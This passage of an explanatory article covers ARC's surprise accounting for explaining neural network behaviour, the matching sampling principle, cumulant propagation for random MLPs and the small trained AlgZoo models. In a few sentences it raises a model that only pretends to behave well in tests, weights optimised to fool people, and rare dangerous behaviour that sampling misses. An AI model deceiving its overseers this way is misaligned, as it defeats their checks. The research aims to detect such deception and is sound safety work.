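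They imply that the two halves tend to disagree. The two members of a pair are always opposite in the first layer, so their correlation is −1. If the gates are random, the correlation halves at each later layer, reaching −0.125 at the final gate. Two independent inputs would both be FALSE a quarter of the time, but this correlation lowers that to 0.21875, so the final OR outputs TRUE with a probability of 0.78125. The 15 extra bits reduce the remaining surprise by 15.08 bits, a net gain of 0.08 bits. A search that kept only clear improvements could easily discard this pattern, although the complete explanation depends on it.

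Finally, the bottom half has an OR wherever the top half has an AND, and vice versa. Stating these seven facts takes 7 bits. Since NOT (A AND B) is the same as (NOT A) OR (NOT B), the bottom half is the negation of the top half. One of the two is always TRUE, so the final OR always outputs TRUE and nothing remains to explain.

This last explanation is a proof, but the best explanation doesn't have to be one. For a circuit that computes a cryptographic hash function, for example, ARC doesn't expect to find a better explanation than one that treats the output as random.

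### Whether 23 bits is the minimum

Hilton built the circuit by choosing the gates and NOTs of the top half at random, making the bottom half the negation of the top, and joining the two with an OR. A circuit of this shape involves 45 binary choices, one for each of its 15 gates and 30 gate inputs. The 22 choices in the top half were free. The other 23 were forced, because 7 gates and 15 inputs had to match the top half and the final gate had to be an OR.

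ARC's general rule is to compare an explanation's total surprise with the amount of optimisation used to produce the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. Both are 23 bits here, so Hilton concludes that no further structure exists, unless his construction was accidentally redundant or a pattern arose by chance.

A direct count suggests that Hilton's recipe fixed more than the behaviour required. Hilton could also have copied the top half unchanged and put a single NOT on the copy's output, and the circuit would still always output TRUE. More generally, each of the seven pairs of gates can be of the same type or of opposite types, provided that the NOTs are in the right places, which gives 128 arrangements that work for the same reason. An explanation that covers them all requires only that the 15 pairs of NOTs fit and that the final gate is an OR,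 so it takes 16 bits and leaves nothing unexplained. Hilton's recipe fixed 23 bits, seven more than this. Knowing how somebody built a system is therefore not enough to find the minimum number of bits, because the recipe may include choices that made no difference.

### Lookup tables

Some networks only memorise facts. ARC considers a lookup table, which lists the network's answers one by one, a good enough explanation of such a network if no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

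A hypothetical network that adds two digits between 0 and 9 has 100 possible inputs and 19 possible answers. If all the answers are equally likely beforehand, a table of the network's answers takes 100 × log₂ 19, or about 425 bits. An explanation of how the weights do the addition is better if the facts it relies on take less than 425 bits in total. If the network had instead memorised 100 random answers, no such explanation would exist and the table would be the best one. A limit on explanation size would reject the table in both cases.

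### Explaining the given circuit, not choosing a simpler one

ARC notes that total surprise is very similar to the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which statisticians use to choose between models of a dataset. In bits, the BIC amounts to the surprise of the data under the fitted model plus ½ log₂ n for each fitted parameter, where n is the number of data points. With 256 data points, each parameter adds 4 bits whatever its value, whereas in surprise accounting the number of bits a fact adds depends on how unlikely it was.

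The formula also looks like the two-part codes used to measure description length. Hilton says that surprise accounting and the minimum description length (MDL) principle share a basic idea but solve different problems. Given the 256 inputs and their outputs, MDL would choose a circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE, because nothing shorter fits the data. That circuit is the best summary of what the original does, but it doesn't explain why the original, with its 15 gates and scattered NOTs, always outputs TRUE, which surprise accounting has to do.

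The same distinction applies to surrogates. The bank's three-rule list describes the network's answers in few bits, but the network's following those rules 90% of the time is a surprising fact about its weights. An explainer who simply asserted this fact would have to count its surprise in the first term.

### The choice of reference class

How surprising each fact is depends on the range of alternatives, which Hilton calls a reference class. In his example, the reference class is circuits in which each gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR, and each input to a gate is equally likely to be negated or not.

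With four equally likely types of gate instead of two, identifying a gate would take 2 bits. The complete explanation would then take 31 bits, with 2 for the final gate, 14 for the seven pairs of gates and 15 for the NOTs. Its total would still be far lower than the others, but the ranking can change when totals are close. If only a quarter of the inputs in the reference class have a NOT, two counterparts differ with a probability of 0.375, so each of the eight differing pairs takes 1.42 bits and each of the seven matching pairs takes 0.68. The total for the explanation based on the pattern of NOTs then rises from 107.17 to 108.24 bits, which makes it worse than the explanation that only mentions the final OR.

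Hilton concedes that the choice of reference class is somewhat arbitrary and that this problem, which description length shares, is unresolved. The problem is worse for a trained neural network, because it is less obvious which other networks to compare it with. ARC would like to allow explanations that combine several reference classes, or that use one that doesn't correspond to any exact set of probabilities, which makes the accounting more flexible but less precise.

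### Behaviour that nobody has checked

Surprise accounting starts from a fact to be explained. In the circuit example, anyone could establish the fact by testing all 256 inputs. But people who worry about an AI model usually want to know whether it would ever do something dangerous, and nobody can test all of its inputs.

Hilton suggests starting with a claim that sampling can support, such as "the model does this less than once in a million times", then finding the explanation of this claim with the lowest total surprise and working out what it implies about rarer cases. He thinks the 23-bit explanation would probably also be the best explanation of the weaker claim that the circuit outputs TRUE for at least 99% of inputs. Anyone who found it would learn that the circuit outputs TRUE for all inputs.

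This works if the same mechanism causes both the common and the rare cases. But a dangerous behaviour might have a separate cause that hardly affects the sampled claim, and a search for low total surprise could leave that cause out.

### Deciding what deserves an explanation

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, argues that with a large network, one also has to choose which behaviours to explain. When GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama", nothing inside the network explains why that was the president's name, so the explanation has to accept the pairing as a brute fact from the training data. One could accept "the model behaves well in tests" as a brute fact in the same way, but the explanation would then miss the possibility that the model is only pretending.

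A search can also explain more than the model knows. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. Deriving the two facts from a theory of gravity would make them less surprising, so a search might use enormous amounts of computation on physics the model never learned. It could then run out of resources before it reached anything relevant to deception. Matolcsi calls the problem of dividing up this effort "capacity allocation". He considers it crucial and extremely hard, and said when he left ARC in 2025 that nobody knew how to solve it.

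ARC's position in 2026 is that everything inside a purely computational system has an explanation. For example, researchers should be able to work out from a chess-playing network's weights how much less often it wins after losing its queen. Brute facts would come only from data about the outside world, and researchers should prefer simple ones to complicated ones like "this model always behaves well". ARC no longer expects to choose which behaviours to explain, and instead hopes to build one explanation of the whole network during training. It hopes to handle unstructured details by using more computation when someone asks about them.

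One of ARC's researchers adds a reason for treating the outside world differently. He argues that training has optimised the model's weights to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them. The data has not been optimised this way, so learning about it from samples should be safe. He also writes that ARC has spent very little time thinking concretely about real-world data, so this part of the reply to Matolcsi is only an outline.

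### The matching sampling principle

Surprise accounting does not reward an explanation that simply states the answer. Asserting that all 256 of the circuit's outputs are TRUE removes 256 bits of surprise from the outputs but adds 256 bits to the explanation, so the total stays the same. This safeguard requires counting the surprise of the explanation, which is difficult for anything large.

ARC's *Competing with sampling*, an account of its work in 2025, sets the target of estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. This doesn't require such a count. The target matters most for rare events. Suppose a detector marks an output as catastrophic only when three conditions hold, and an analysis of the network shows that they are independent. If each holds in one run in a million, all three hold in one run in 10¹⁸. Sampling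 would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate that probability, but about three million are enough to estimate the three conditions' probabilities separately.

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that every type of network has an estimator that can do as well as sampling if it receives a suitable explanation. The estimator gets the network's weights, the explanation and a tolerance ε. Leaving aside constant factors in the limits on length and time, ARC requires the following:

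- The explanation is no longer than the list of the network's weights.
- The estimator takes no longer than 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random runs.
- The estimator is "mechanistic".

If a network outputs 1 ("yes") for half of its inputs and 0 ("no") for the rest, its output has a variance of 0.25. With ε = 0.1, the estimator may take as long as 100 runs of the network, and its squared error must be at most 0.0025, so its typical error can be at most about 0.05.

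ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Loosely, it means that the estimator works from the network's structure and never assumes that inputs it hasn't checked behave like those it has. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, and the estimator then runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets a 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1, but a mechanistic estimator would put it at 100/2ⁿ, because it still uses the estimate of 0 for the inputs it hasn't run. If the network outputs 1 on every input, ARC believes there is a short explanation of why, but the estimator can't answer 1 until it has that explanation.

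The limit on length doesn't prevent cheating by itself. A copy of the network would fit within the limit, but it wouldn't help, since the estimator already has the weights. However, an explanation could also state the correct average, and the estimator could repeat it. ARC therefore splits the network's input into two parts, a context and the rest. The estimator has to find the average output for a randomly chosen context, and ARC averages its error over contexts. A 100-bit context has more than 10³⁰ possible values, so the explanation can't list all the answers and has to contain information that helps with most of them.

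An explanation doesn't have to include every fact about the network. ARC gives the example of a circuit with 100 inputs, of which only the first ten affect the output. The circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those ten. The explanation needs to include only the fact that the other 90 inputs don't matter. The 49% is a coincidence, and the estimator can find it by checking all 1,024 combinations. With time to check only half of them, the estimator would do only slightly better than sampling, which is why the principle requires estimators only to match sampling.

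ARC doesn't require anyone to understand the explanation. It may be as large and as incomprehensible as the network, because only an algorithm has to use it. A limit on rules or edges is meant to keep an explanation simple enough for a person to follow, but ARC's limit on length has a different purpose. An explanation that met all of ARC's conditions could still be useless to the bank's loan officers.

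An explanation is also of little use if nobody can find it. ARC therefore proposes a stronger version of the conjecture, in which a second algorithm builds the explanation while the network trains and takes at most a constant factor longer than the training. If this is possible, explaining a network might double the computation needed to produce it.

### Results on random networks

By the end of 2025, ARC had estimators that matched sampling for several mathematical problems, such as estimating the chance that a random point satisfies a list of random linear inequalities. ARC has since described more general methods for such problems.

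Its main result so far concerns networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every unit in one layer feeds into every unit in the next. They estimate an MLP's average output over random inputs without running the network on any of them.

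The algorithm, cumulant propagation, tracks the distribution of activations from layer to layer using summary statistics called cumulants. The first cumulant is the mean, the second covers variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The inputs follow a known bell curve, so their cumulants are known exactly. The algorithm uses them to estimate the cumulants of the first layer's activations, then uses those to estimate the second layer's, and so on to the output. Tracking higher cumulants reduces the error but takes more computation, so the method has a trade-off curve of its own. It doesn't need a separate explanation of the network, because random weights have no learned structure to describe.

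For a fixed number of layers, sampling reaches a squared error of around ε² in time proportional to n²/ε², where n is the number of units per layer. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues prove that their best algorithm needs time proportional to n/ε² when ε is small enough. They prove this for networks whose units apply polynomial functions, but they also ran experiments with the more common ReLU. With 4 hidden layers of 256 units, their algorithms beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

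The advantage was larger for rare events. Sampling with N runs gives almost no information about an event much rarer than 1 in N. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports that, with a similar amount of computation, the new method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than 1 in N with a relative error under 30%.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because ARC made no serious attempt to optimise them for the hardware. They also get worse as networks get deeper, and ARC lists networks whose depth grows in proportion to their width as an open problem. In 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd launched a contest to improve the algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes. AIcrowd describes trained networks as the ultimate goal, but the contest begins with random ones because they are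 easier.

### Trained networks, and what became of surprise accounting

The method relies on random weights. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the algorithm would have to know which ones to track. ARC suspects that an explanation updated at each training step could identify them, possibly by describing a more structured distribution from which the trained weights would be a typical draw. If so, finding a good reference class would become part of finding the explanation. According to ARC's 2026 overview, ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

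Even tiny trained networks are hard to explain. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks on sequences of numbers. The smallest that ARC analyses in detail has 10 parameters and has to find the smaller of two numbers. It makes a mistake about once in 13,000 attempts. ARC worked out how the network divides the possible inputs into regions and estimated the error rate with a handful of calculations, where sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

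They also calculated the total surprise, which came to about 40 bits:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and the sizes of four of them
- 4 bits for checking which of two coefficients was larger in each of four regions
- 22 bits for two further regions, where the two coefficients are equal to within about one part in 2,048

The explanation left almost nothing unexplained. ARC defines full understanding as a total surprise no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the model. The researchers think 40 bits plausibly meets this standard, since training probably had to make the coefficients in the last two regions almost equal. They didn't measure the optimisation independently, so this is a judgement. The comparison can also mislead, as the random circuit shows, because some of the 40 bits may describe choices that made no difference.

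The next model has 32 parameters, and ARC more or less understands it. The one after that has 432 parameters and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers worked out what 5 of its 16 internal units do, and used the same idea to build a different network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But they couldn't turn this partial understanding into a good estimate of the original model's accuracy. Checking the regions one by one doesn't work either, because their number grows exponentially with sequence length, so the surprise of such an explanation would soon far exceed the number of bits in the weights. ARC would regard even matching random sampling on most of the larger models in the collection as a major breakthrough.

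ARC still uses surprise accounting, but in a smaller role. In 2024, it planned to train explanations with adjustable parameters to minimise total surprise. By 2026, it was using surprise accounting to judge whether it fully understood a model, but for most practical purposes it compared squared error with the amount of computation used. ARC finds this second measure easier to work with and more relevant to estimating rare events, and generally considers matching the performance of sampling easier than reaching full understanding. Outside ARC, the software library *candle-mi 0.1.8* includes a module for surprise accounting on AlgZoo models.

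In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, describes its research as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.
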